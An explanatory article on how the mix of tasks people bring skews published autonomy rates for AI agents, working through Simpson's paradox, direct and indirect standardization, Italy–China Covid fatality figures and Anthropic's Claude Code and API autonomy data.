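# How task mix distorts comparisons of AI agent autonomy rates, and whether standardization can correct it

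## How the tasks people bring enter an autonomy rate

An autonomy rate is a share or an average meant to show how far an AI agent works without human direction. A typical one is the percentage of sessions the agent finishes with no person stepping in. Companies that build agents publish these rates, and engineering teams set targets for them. Each rate is an average over the tasks people happen to bring to the product, so a product used mostly for small routine jobs can have a higher rate than a competitor whose agent needs less help with every type of job.

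There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) puts more emphasis on purpose, defining an agent as a system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy, and acts toward goals a user has specified. A coding assistant that edits files and runs tests fits both definitions.

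Autonomy is harder to define. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), following the OECD, describes it as an agent's ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance, which makes it sound like a property of the software. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, separate from capability, and grade it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Anthropic likewise treats autonomy as a property of the deployment, produced jointly by the model's behavior, the user's oversight habits and the product's design. On that view, the same model can show quite different autonomy in two products. Users also choose the tasks, and that choice affects every measure in use.

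### What gets counted

The strictest common measure is the share of tasks finished without intervention. *Agent Autonomy Score*, a guide for engineering teams from the software consultancy VirtusLab, counts a task as autonomous only if the agent takes it from assignment to merge (the point where the new code joins the project) with no human help. A task doesn't count if a person answers even one clarifying question or fixes a line of code by hand. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* is instead based on sessions with ten or more tool calls (each a single use of a tool by the agent). A developer who runs nine-call sessions all day therefore scores lower than one who occasionally runs a ten-call session.

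Other figures measure how often an agent needs the user's permission. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a mode in which a second model reviews doubtful actions in the user's place. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. The other 93% are not necessarily autonomous in VirtusLab's sense, because the user may still have corrected the agent several times.

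Anthropic reported in February 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions if they had used it for fewer than 50 sessions, and in over 40% if they had reached 750. Those figures are now out of date. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would approve actions automatically, subject to a classifier's check, unless the user had chosen another setting. A change of default can shift an auto-approval rate substantially even when the agent and its tasks stay the same. It may also have little effect on how much people actually direct the agent, since users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts they saw.

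Running time is another possible measure of autonomy. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The company calls this an imperfect proxy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* uses total daily running time for its agent Codex.

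Autonomy is also measured with counts and ratings. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counted about ten actions by Claude for each prompt. It also used a model to attribute the decisions in each session. By that attribution, Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work and 30% of those about what to do. Anthropic cannot see whole sessions from customers who build on Claude through its API, so it had Claude rate the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10. It considers the scores useful for comparing actions but does not treat them as absolute measurements.

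These measures can give conflicting results for the same people. Experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically than new users did, which suggests more autonomy, but they also interrupted the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5%), which suggests less. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users having moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. A comparison therefore needs to use the same measure on both sides before it can account for task mix.

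### The crude rate as a weighted average

Suppose the measure is settled and someone has sorted the sessions into categories of task. The task mix is the set of shares of a product's use that fall into each category. The rate within one category is a category-specific rate (epidemiologists say "stratum-specific"), and the overall rate, with no adjustment for mix, is the crude rate. One identity connects them:

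crude rate = sum over all categories of (share of use × category-specific rate)

This is arithmetic and requires no assumption about why the rates differ. It holds exactly for any sorting that puts each session into a single category.

An agent might finish 90% of quick edits without intervention and 40% of large refactors, which restructure existing code across many files. If nine in ten sessions are edits and the rest are refactors, the crude rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%, or 85%. If users grow more ambitious and refactors rise to three in ten sessions, the crude rate falls to 75%, even though the agent performs each type of task as well as before. The mix also determines how much a real improvement changes the crude rate. Raising the rate on refactors from 40% to 50% adds one percentage point when refactors are a tenth of sessions, and seven points when they are seven tenths.

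The identity applies to shares and means. It does not hold for medians and percentiles, but these also depend on the mix, and an extreme percentile can change sharply because so few turns determine it. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile fell after mid-January 2026. The likely reasons it gave included a user base that doubled by mid-February and a shift after the holidays from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. Both would have changed the mix of users and tasks.

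The task mix also depends on the unit being counted. If an edit takes 5 actions and a refactor takes 50, then in a product with 900 edit sessions and 100 refactor sessions, refactors make up 10% of sessions but 53% of actions. Anthropic warns of a similar effect in its sample of tool calls, where deployments that make many calls in sequence carry more weight than those that need only a few.

The consultancy VirtusLab suggests that teams can expect scores of 90% or more on bounded jobs such as updating documentation, and 40 to 60% on exploratory ones such as designing a new feature. These are targets, not measurements, but VirtusLab rightly concludes that a team-level score of 60% cannot be interpreted without knowing which tasks the team assigned. In Anthropic's tool-call data, however, human involvement is less common on complex tasks than on simple ones. Task mixes also differ between products.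 Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that what people take away from a session with Claude depends heavily on whether they are using chat, the coding tool or Cowork, its agent for general work.

### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented. Products A and B each have 1,000 sessions, and the autonomy rate is the share finished without intervention.

| | Quick edits | Large refactors | All sessions |
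|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, sessions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Product A, finished without intervention | 810 (90%) | 40 (40%) | 850 (85.0%) |
| Product B, sessions | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Product B, finished without intervention | 285 (95%) | 350 (50%) | 635 (63.5%) |

B leads by 5 points on edits and by 10 on refactors, but trails by 21.5 points overall. A user would need to intervene less often with B on either kind of task, yet someone choosing by the crude rates would pick A.

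Both crude rates are correct. A manager deciding how many people should stand by to help B's agent needs the 63.5%, because that is the rate on B's actual workload. But reading the 21.5-point gap as a difference between the agents is a mistake.

Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when one group has the higher rate in every category but the lower rate overall. The name refers to Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, though Karl Pearson had described it in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, Yule advised checking any association again within sub-groups. For example, skeptics of smallpox vaccination held that vaccinated people escaped the disease only because they tended to live in more sanitary conditions. Yule answered that one could test this by looking only at people who lived in sanitary conditions, or only at people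 who did not.

The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* describes a hospital with 100 male and 100 female patients, where 30% of the men and 60% of the women die. Doctors give a new treatment to 80% of the men and 40% of the women, then publish the results without separating the sexes. Even if the treatment does nothing, 40% of treated patients die compared with 52.5% of untreated ones, so it appears to save lives. In Simpson's own table, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces, treated patients do slightly better among both men and women, but treated and untreated patients each recover at exactly 50% overall. This is not strictly a reversal, so Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, extend the term "Simpson's paradox" to cases where a difference present in every subgroup vanishes in the total.

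### When the ranking reverses

With two categories, the gap between the crude rates splits exactly into two parts:

A's crude rate − B's crude rate = (difference in mix × gap between easy and hard tasks) − B's lead within categories

Edits make up 90% of A's sessions and 30% of B's, a difference of 60 points. The autonomy rate is higher on edits than on refactors by 50 points for A and 45 for B, or 47.5 on average. Multiplying 0.60 by 47.5 gives a composition effect of 28.5 points in A's favor, which is the part of the difference in overall rates that comes from the task mixes. B's rate is 5 points higher than A's on edits and 10 points higher on refactors. Weighted by the average of the two mixes, 60% edits and 40% refactors, B's lead is 7 points. Subtracting 7 from 28.5 gives A's overall lead of 21.5 points in the table.

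A product that leads in every category still has a lower overall autonomy rate when its task mix is harder and the composition effect is larger than its lead. Here the composition effect is about four times the lead.

Two simpler checks can rule out a reversal without this calculation. If the two products have the same task mix, the composition effect is zero and the better product stays ahead. A reversal is also impossible if the better product's lowest category rate is above the other's highest. Here the rates overlap, because B's rate on refactors (50%) is below A's on edits (90%). If B instead finished 92% of refactors and 95% of edits alone, its average would be at least 92% with any mix, and A's could not exceed 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that when the ranges overlap, some choice of sub-group sizes will always produce a reversal.

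### Distortion without a reversal

Keep A as it is, at 85.0% with nine edits in every ten sessions, and vary only the tasks that people bring to B.

| Edits as a share of B's sessions | B's crude rate | B's crude rate minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63.5% | −21.5 points |
| 70% | 81.5% | −3.5 points |
| 80% | 86.0% | +1.0 point |
| 90% | 90.5% | +5.5 points |
| 100% | 95.0% | +10.0 points |

B's crude rate passes A's when edits make up about 78% of B's sessions, but just above that point it still greatly understates B's lead. At 80%, the two products look nearly equal, although B leads by 5 points on one kind of task and by 10 on the other. Task mix can also exaggerate the better product's lead. If edits were 70% of A's sessions and 90% of B's, the crude rates would be 75.0% and 90.5%, a gap of 15.5 points, even though B's lead on either kind of task is at most 10.

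The encyclopedia uses the term "amalgamation paradox" for an overall gap that lies outside the range of the gaps within categories. Reversals are one form of it, and they may be fairly rare. Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in 2009 put the chance of a reversal at 3% or less in randomly generated tables. According to the encyclopedia, the figure may not carry over fully to real data, and random tables are a poor guide to AI products because companies aim those products at different work. Still, a reversal requires a composition effect larger than the entire lead, while any composition effect will shrink or inflate a gap. Most of the theory nevertheless concerns reversals. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay note that aggregation can weaken a difference without eliminating it, but they leave a formal treatment for later work. For anyone comparing products, a weakened difference is probably more misleading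 than a reversal. A reversal is startling as soon as somebody splits the data by task, but a lead that has shrunk to one point looks like an ordinary finding that two products are about equally good.

In some comparisons, neither product is better at every type of task. If B in the example instead finished only 85% of edits alone, and still 50% of refactors, A would be better at edits and B at refactors. A would then lead by 85.0% to 81.5% if both products had a mix of 90% edits, and B would lead by 60.5% to 55.0% if both had 30% edits. Equal mixes remove the composition effect here, but the winner still depends on which mix the products share. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, where none of five real agents had the best acceptance rate for its code in every category of task. Standardization, the method epidemiologists use to compare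 death rates between populations of different ages, can give two products the same mix, but somebody has to choose that mix.

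## Covid-19 deaths in Italy and China: a real reversal and two ways to standardize

The reversal between the fictional products A and B also appeared in official figures early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares two national reports on the case fatality rate, the share of confirmed cases that end in death. China's report, from 17 February 2020, covered 44,672 cases, and Italy's, from 9 March, covered 8,026. The overall rate was higher in Italy (4.4%) than in China (2.3%), but Italy had the lower rate in every ten-year age group except the youngest, where neither country had recorded a death.

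| Age | Share of Italy's cases | Share of China's cases | Fatality rate, Italy | Fatality rate, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–19 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 20–29 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 30–39 | 5.9% | 17.0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 50–59 | 18.1% | 22.4% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 60–69 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 70–79 | 22.2% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
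| 80 and over | 19.1% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| All ages | 100% | 100% | 4.4% | 2.3% |

Age groups here correspond to task categories, and the age distribution of cases corresponds to the task mix. People aged 70 or over made up 41% of Italy's cases and 12% of China's, and in both countries they died far more often than younger patients.

Italy's population is older than China's, with a median age of 45.4 against 38.4, but that only partly explains why its Covid-19 patients were older. People aged 80 or over were 7.5% of Italy's population and 19.1% of its cases, compared with 1.8% of China's population and 3.2% of its cases. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that testing policies and the amount of contact between generations also mattered. An adjustment for age therefore has to use the ages of the patients, because the ages of the general population would miss much of the difference.

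### Direct standardization

The methods for making this adjustment date from an argument about English death rates. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014), Edwin Chadwick proposed in December 1843 comparing the health of districts by average age at death. The actuary F. G. P. Neison objected that no two districts had the same age distribution. In January 1844 he showed the Statistical Society of London what each district's average would have been if its population had London's age distribution. In 1883 the official statistics for England and Wales began to use direct standardization routinely, with the 1881 census as the standard.

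In today's form:

directly standardized rate = sum over all categories of (standard mix weight × the group's own rate)

This is the formula for the crude rate with one change: a common set of weights replaces each group's own mix. The steps are:

1. Choose a standard mix, with weights that add up to 1.
2. Work out each group's own rate in every category.
3. Multiply each rate by the weight for its category and add up the results.
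4. Use the same weights for every group in the comparison.

Suppose China's cases supply the standard mix. At Italy's rates, China's 44,672 patients would have suffered about 30 deaths under the age of 60, 216 among people in their sixties, 250 in their seventies and 186 at 80 or over. That makes 682 deaths, or 1.53% of cases. China's actual rate was 2.29%, so with the same ages Italy has the lower rate. Other standard mixes give different figures:

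| Standard mix | Italy | China | Italy minus China |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cases | 1.53% | 2.29% | −0.76 points |
| Both countries' cases pooled | 1.97% | 2.79% | −0.82 points |
| Italy's cases | 4.45% | 5.56% | −1.11 points |

Italy's fatality rate is lower each time, as it must be when China's rate isn't lower in any age group. The size of the gap varies because Italy's advantage was more than a percentage point in each age group from 50 upward and much smaller below that. An older standard mix widens the gap by giving more weight to the ages where the advantage was large.

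Von Kügelgen and colleagues report the first line of this table as an effect of −0.8 points. They also calculate that giving China Italy's age mix, while keeping China's own rates, would raise its fatality rate by 3.3 points. These effects add up to 2.5 points, not the crude gap of 2.2, because both calculations start from China. Averaging over the two countries, as in the earlier calculation for A and B, removes the discrepancy. The composition effect is then 3.1 points and Italy's advantage is 0.9, which leaves a gap of 2.2.

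A standardized rate has no meaning on its own, because it depends on the standard population chosen. When the United States replaced its 1940 standard population with one for 2000, the age-adjusted death rate for 1995 went from 503.9 to 918.5 per 100,000, though the number of deaths was unchanged. Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, call the choice of standard "to some extent arbitrary" and advise only that the standard should not be abnormal compared with the populations being studied.

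The choice of standard usually has little effect on comparisons, but it can change the ranking when neither group does better at every age. Green, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *The confounded crude case-fatality rates (CFR) for COVID-19*, standardized the rates of seven countries to the combined age mix of all their cases. Israel's adjusted rate was 4.49% and China's 4.20%. Israel had a lower rate than China at every age from 10 to 79 but a higher one at 80 and over (21.0% against 14.8%), and that oldest group made up about 18% of the combined cases. It made up only 3% of China's cases, and standardizing to China's age mix lowers Israel's rate to about 1.5%, well below China's 2.3%. Curtin and Klein, in *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, a note for users of American health statistics, recommend comparing the age groups one by one instead of standardizing when two standards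 give different answers. This is also sound advice for AI products, with task types in place of age groups.

### Indirect standardization

Neison also mentioned a second approach, which was to apply one set of death rates to different populations. Actuaries had used versions of it in the eighteenth century, though Keiding and Clayton found no sign that he knew their work. The result is an observed-to-expected ratio, called the standardized mortality ratio when the events are deaths:

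observed-to-expected ratio = observed total ÷ sum over all categories of (the group's own count × the reference rate)

The steps are:

1. Choose a reference rate for every category, from a larger population or from one of the groups.
2. Count the group's own cases in each category.
3. Multiply each count by the reference rate and add up the results to get the expected total.
4. Divide the total that actually occurred by the expected total.

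At China's death rates for each age group, Italy's 8,026 patients would have had about 446 deaths: 25 under the age of 60, 53 among people in their sixties, 142 in their seventies and 226 at 80 or over. Italy recorded 357, a fifth fewer, which is a ratio of 0.80. Multiplying that ratio by China's crude rate of 2.29% gives Italy an indirectly standardized rate of 1.83%.

In 1934, Udny Yule published a simple formula for the standard error of such a ratio, which is roughly the square root of the observed number, divided by the expected number. If we treat China's rates as exact, Italy's ratio has a standard error of 0.04 and a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 0.88, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

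*Indirect standardization* (Gianicolo, Blettner and Stang, 2026) argues for dropping the names "direct" and "indirect" because both methods compute weighted sums of category-specific rates and differ only in where the weights come from. In the Covid data, using the mix of Italy's own cases as the standard gives directly standardized rates of 4.45% for Italy and 5.56% for China, and the ratio of Italy's rate to China's is again 0.80. The paper's own example is stomach cancer among men. The crude rate in Cali, Colombia, was 0.94 times the rate in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, but Cali's population was younger. With Cali's age mix as the weights for both places, the ratio was 1.91.

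### Products A and B

For A and B, the pooled sessions can supply both the standard mix and the reference rates. Together the products have 1,200 edits and 800 refactors, so the standard mix is 60% edits and 40% refactors. Direct standardization then gives

A: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

B: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

The indirect method uses pooled reference rates of 91.25% on edits (1,095 of 1,200 sessions finished without intervention) and 48.75% on refactors (390 of 800). At those rates, A's 900 edits and 100 refactors should yield 870 sessions finished without intervention, and B's 300 edits and 700 refactors should yield 615.

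| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Crude autonomy rate | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Directly standardized rate | 70% | 77% |
| Sessions finished without intervention | 850 | 635 |
| Sessions expected at pooled rates | 870 | 615 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.977 | 1.033 |

Both methods put B ahead, but the difference is smaller with indirect standardization. B's directly standardized rate is 10% higher than A's, while its observed-to-expected ratio is about 6% higher. (Unlike with deaths, a ratio above 1 is good here.)

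Much of this comes from the pooled reference rates. B supplied 700 of the 800 refactors, so the reference rate for refactors is nearly B's own, and A supplied 900 of the 1,200 edits. Each product is therefore largely compared with itself. With A's rates as the reference instead, B would be expected to finish 550 sessions alone. It actually finished 635, a ratio of 1.155. Even then, two indirect ratios are not strictly comparable, because each depends on its own product's task mix.

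### Data needs and small numbers

Direct standardization requires a rate for every group in every category with a nonzero weight. If product A had never handled a refactor, it would have no rate for refactors, and the analyst would have to drop that category or guess the rate.

The indirect method needs less data about the group under study. Italy's ratio can be calculated from its total deaths and the number of patients in each age group, without knowing the ages of those who died. This has long been the method's practical appeal. Keiding and Clayton describe a 1905 study of England's falling birth rate, done when birth records did not give the mother's age. The researchers could still estimate expected births by applying Swedish birth rates for each age to the women of England.

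Similarly, if a company publishes its overall autonomy rate and task mix but not its rate for each kind of task, an analyst can use the indirect method but not the direct one. The reference rates must come from elsewhere, and they cannot be the pooled rates for A and B, because calculating those requires the full breakdown for both products. An analyst who knew only B's overall rate and task mix could still use A's rates to get the ratio of 1.155.

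The main statistical weakness of direct standardization is its sensitivity to small categories. Italy's fatality rates for patients under 60 are based on four deaths. If one more of the 470 Italian patients in their thirties had died, the 682 deaths calculated with China's age mix would have risen by 16, because China had 16 times as many patients of that age. One more death among Italians aged 80 or over would have added less than one. In the indirect ratio, either death would have raised the observed total from 357 to 358.

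The imbalance can be far greater. *Comparison of Suicide Rates Among US Veteran and Nonveteran Populations* standardized the suicide rate of American veterans to the general population, which has a much larger share of young women than the veteran population. One additional suicide by a female veteran under 34 would have shifted the result more than 50 times as much as one by a male veteran over 75.

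Curtin and Klein suggest a very rough minimum of 25 deaths over all ages for a directly standardized rate. Italy had 357 deaths but only one among people in their forties, so meeting a minimum for the total does little to ensure that the rate for each age group is reliable. The number of cases in each heavily weighted category matters more. Product A has only 100 refactors, and the standard mix raises their weight from 10% to 40%. If the sessions are independent, the margin of error on A's autonomy rate doubles from about 2 points for the crude rate to about 4 for the standardized one. B's 7-point lead then has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

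*A Necessary and Sufficient Condition of Comparability for Using Standardized Mortality Ratio* describes the resulting trade-off in general terms. Direct indexes can be compared strictly with one another but are unstable in small populations, while indirect ratios are stable but lack a common reference.

The problem is acute when comparing hospitals, because patients differ in many ways at once and most combinations of age, illness and severity are rare. *Direct risk standardisation* describes a common solution, which is to fit a logistic regression to patients from all hospitals, use it to estimate each patient's probability of dying, and add up those probabilities to get each hospital's expected deaths. The same approach could produce an expected number of autonomous sessions from the size, language and type of each coding task, without a separate cell for every combination. The result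 would depend on how well the model fits.

### Differences that age adjustment leaves in place

Standardizing by age removes only the effect of age. Italy's lower rates on 9 March may partly reflect timing. Deaths can follow diagnosis by weeks, and Italy's case count rose from 8,026 to 13,317 in the next three days, so many patients who would later die still counted as survivors. Green and colleagues note that this delay distorts case fatality rates most when cases are rising rapidly.

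The reversal was short-lived. In Italy's next report, on 12 March, the fatality rate was already above China's for people in their seventies (9.6%) and for those aged 80 or over (17.0%). With China's age mix as the standard, Italy's overall rate rose from 1.5% on 9 March to 2.1% on 12 March and 3.5% on 19 March, compared with China's 2.3%. The contribution of Italy's older patients stayed between 3 and 3.5 points until late May, so almost all of the change came from the rates within age groups. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that northern Italy's hospitals were reported to be close to collapse at the time, but they call any explanation speculative. Delayed deaths would also have raised the rates. In the later figures that Green and colleagues used, Italy's crude rate was 6.2 times China's, and its age-adjusted rate was 2.6 times as high.

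Testing is another difference that age cannot account for. Most people on the cruise ship Diamond Princess were tested, and about half of the 619 cases found had no symptoms. Only 7 of the 619 died, although three-quarters were 60 or older. At China's age-specific fatality rates, 34 would have died, so the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.21. Testing on the ship probably found mild infections that went undetected elsewhere. An AI product that logs every trivial request as a session could gain a high autonomy rate in a similar way, and standardizing by type of task would not reveal it.

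Omitting a category can reverse a standardized result. Keiding and Clayton retell an example published in 1882 by the Danish economist Harald Westergaard. Danish doctors had suffered 341 deaths, while national rates for men of the same ages predicted 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors were concentrated in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and the doctors appeared healthier than comparable men. He advised dividing the data until further division no longer changed the result, but each division leaves fewer cases in every category.

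## Claude's tool calls and coding sessions, by complexity of task

Agent logs don't label tasks by kind the way death records list age, so someone has to read the work and classify it. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic used Claude to do this. The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and separately analyzed interactive Claude Code sessions. Complex tasks look more autonomous than simple ones on the API, but less autonomous in Claude Code.

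### How Claude labeled the calls

For each tool call, Claude read the full context, including the conversation history and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and estimated how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. Anthropic's example of minimal complexity is editing a line of code. Its examples of high complexity are writing a compiler and autonomously finding zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

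By these labels, 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on high-complexity tasks and 73% across all calls. If all three figures use the same label, and involvement on tasks of intermediate complexity falls between 67% and 87%, then minimal-complexity calls can make up at most 30% of the total and high-complexity calls at most 70%. A larger share of either would move the average away from 73%.

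With nearly a million calls, sampling error is tiny, so labeling errors matter much more. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when it had none. Many transcripts contain text by a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a message the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds, which makes the shares of calls without a human, 13% and 33%, lower bounds.

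Upper bounds on two shares don't put a bound on the gap between them. If Claude mislabeled one in five calls without a human as having one, at both levels of complexity, the true shares without a human would be 16% and 41%, and the gap would be 25 points instead of 20. If it made the mistake mainly on simple tasks, which is plausible because moderating a message is simple work, the gap would be smaller than 20 points. The gap would vanish only if Claude mislabeled about 60% of the calls without a human on simple tasks and none on complex ones. Anthropic says the mistake happens "sometimes," which doesn't suggest a rate as high as 60%, so complex tasks probably do have the larger share without a human, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

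The two labels may also not be independent. The same model produced both from the same text, and it may have rated some tasks as complex partly because the agent was working alone. Anthropic's own example of a complex task includes the word "autonomously", which shows how easily the two ideas can be confused.

The upper bound also covers only what appears in the transcript. Anthropic points out that a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where the company cannot observe it, so total oversight could be higher than the labels suggest. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do* describes the 87% and 67% as levels of "human oversight", which is more than the data can support.

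Machine text can be mistaken for human text in Claude Code transcripts too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used messages typed by people to estimate how long they had spent working. But when a user has Claude Code start further sessions, the model writes messages that can look like the user's own. A spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious errors, though that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

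### Two measures that move in opposite directions

Anthropic measured how often Claude stopped to ask a clarifying question, and how often users interrupted it, in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Both became more common as tasks became more complex. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on minimal ones. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post from a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

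The same change in task mix will therefore move the two measures in opposite directions. The table below assumes that every task is either minimal or high in complexity, and that the high-complexity share rises from 20% to 60%. It uses 8.2%, half of 16.4%, as the rate of clarifying questions on minimal tasks. The true rate must be lower, so the table understates the change.

| | Minimal complexity | High complexity | Overall, 20% high | Overall, 60% high |
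|---|---|---|---|---|
| API tool calls with no human involved | 13% | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| Claude Code turns with a clarifying question | 8.2% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 13.1% |

On the API, the share of calls without a human rises from 17% to 25%, even though behavior on each task stays the same. Someone looking only at that share would conclude that people were supervising their agents less. In Claude Code, the same shift in task mix makes the agent stop and ask more often, so someone looking only at how often it asks would conclude that it had become more dependent on its users.

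The two datasets come from different products, which might explain the contrast, but the difference in the unit of counting is enough to produce it. In a hypothetical example, a simple task needs two actions and a person approves one, while a complex task needs 50 actions and a person steps in five times. From the simple task to the complex one, the share of actions with a person involved falls from 50% to 10%, while the number of interventions per task rises from one to five.

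Two measures of autonomy have also moved in opposite directions within a single product. In the March report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product, in November 2025 and February 2026. Tasks had become slightly simpler. The average schooling reflected in users' prompts, for example, fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Claude's ratings of how much autonomy users granted it rose, but the share of conversations in which people collaborated with Claude instead of delegating the task also rose slightly. Coding was moving from chat to the API at the time and casual questions were increasing, so task mix probably contributed to both changes, though the report does not separate its effect.

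The scores from the two products called "Agent Autonomy Score" should likewise move in opposite directions when a team takes on harder projects. Harder work usually takes more tool calls, which raises GitKraken's score, but it also gives the agent more occasions to ask a question, which lowers VirtusLab's. An analyst therefore can't assume that a harder task mix makes an agent look worse, and has to check the direction of the effect for each measure.

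### Why people are less involved in complex calls

Anthropic gives two likely explanations for the API pattern. Approving each step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more independence.

Some of Anthropic's internal data fits the practical explanation that few people would want to approve a long series of actions one by one. Anthropic analyzed 200,000 of its employees' Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, the average longest run of tool calls without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. But the models also improved over that period, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

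A better test would compare tasks of equal complexity but different length. If the practical explanation is right, the longer tasks should have less human involvement. Anthropic cannot easily run this test on its API data because it cannot see whole sessions there.

The experience explanation requires that experienced users both bring harder tasks and delegate more. On Claude.ai, only the first is true. Anthropic found that the schooling needed to understand a user's prompt rose by almost a year for each additional year since sign-up. But people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely to hand Claude a task with a simple directive. The Business Engineer, a business newsletter, reports a difference of 8.7 percentage points. This is evidence against a general rule that experience leads to delegation. It is weaker evidence about the API, where customers build agents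 instead of chatting and Anthropic cannot measure how long users have had experience with Claude. The Claude.ai sample also leaves out everyone who tried the product and gave up.

Data from Claude Code give the experience explanation more support. Long-standing users use automatic approval more often, and Anthropic also found that a prompt from someone expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice, with a gap within every kind of work. Expertise in a task is different from experience with the tool, but the result shows that how much an agent does alone depends on the user as well as the task.

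Task mix could also be distorting the comparison between Claude Code's new users, who interrupt in about 5% of turns, and its experienced users, who interrupt in about 9%. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may be doing harder tasks, which need more human input. If complexity alone determined how often people interrupt, no mix of tasks could produce an average rate above 7.1%, the rate for the most complex goals. Experienced users exceed that rate, so they must interrupt more than other people do on at least some tasks of the same rated complexity, provided that the two analyses count turns in the same way and cover similar users. Harder tasks may therefore explain some of the difference between new and experienced users, but not all of it.

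Many complex API calls may also come from tests. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups of calls were security evaluations, and its labels do not distinguish tests from real use. Developers often make tests difficult on purpose, and nobody approves each step of an automated test. Human involvement on complex tasks could be low for that reason alone, regardless of users' experience or the number of steps in the work.

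Some very simple work is highly autonomous too. On Anthropic's autonomy scale from 1 to 10, automated system health checks averaged 8.0 and meeting reminders 7.6, while minor code tweaks scored only 3 to 4. Health checks and reminders typically run on a schedule or a trigger, with no one present. Whether a person, a schedule or a test harness started a call might therefore explain more of the variation in autonomy than complexity does. Anthropic could sort calls this way and measure how much of the 20-point gap remains among those started by a person.

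### The longest turns

The same uncertainty affects trends. Anthropic's most prominent evidence that Claude Code is becoming more autonomous is that the 99.9th percentile of turn duration nearly doubled, to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that model capability was not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that experienced users also came to trust Claude Code more and attempted more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself improved.

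Anthropic suggested the doubled user base and the end of holiday hobby projects as reasons for the decline after mid-January. New users could greatly affect such an extreme percentile. If they made half of all turns but none of the very long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of established users' turns, and the published figure would be the established users' 99.8th percentile instead of their 99.9th. If one in 1,000 of established users' turns lasted more than 45 minutes and one in 500 lasted more than 35, the figure would drop from 45 minutes to 35 without any change in how those users worked. The real effect would be smaller if new users made fewer than half of the turns, as seems likely.

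Anthropic could test this by following a fixed group of users, such as everyone who had signed up by the end of October. If the group's 99.9th percentile held steady after mid-January while the overall figure fell, new users would explain the decline. If the group's percentile also fell, the cause would have to include something that affected established users, such as a change in their tasks.

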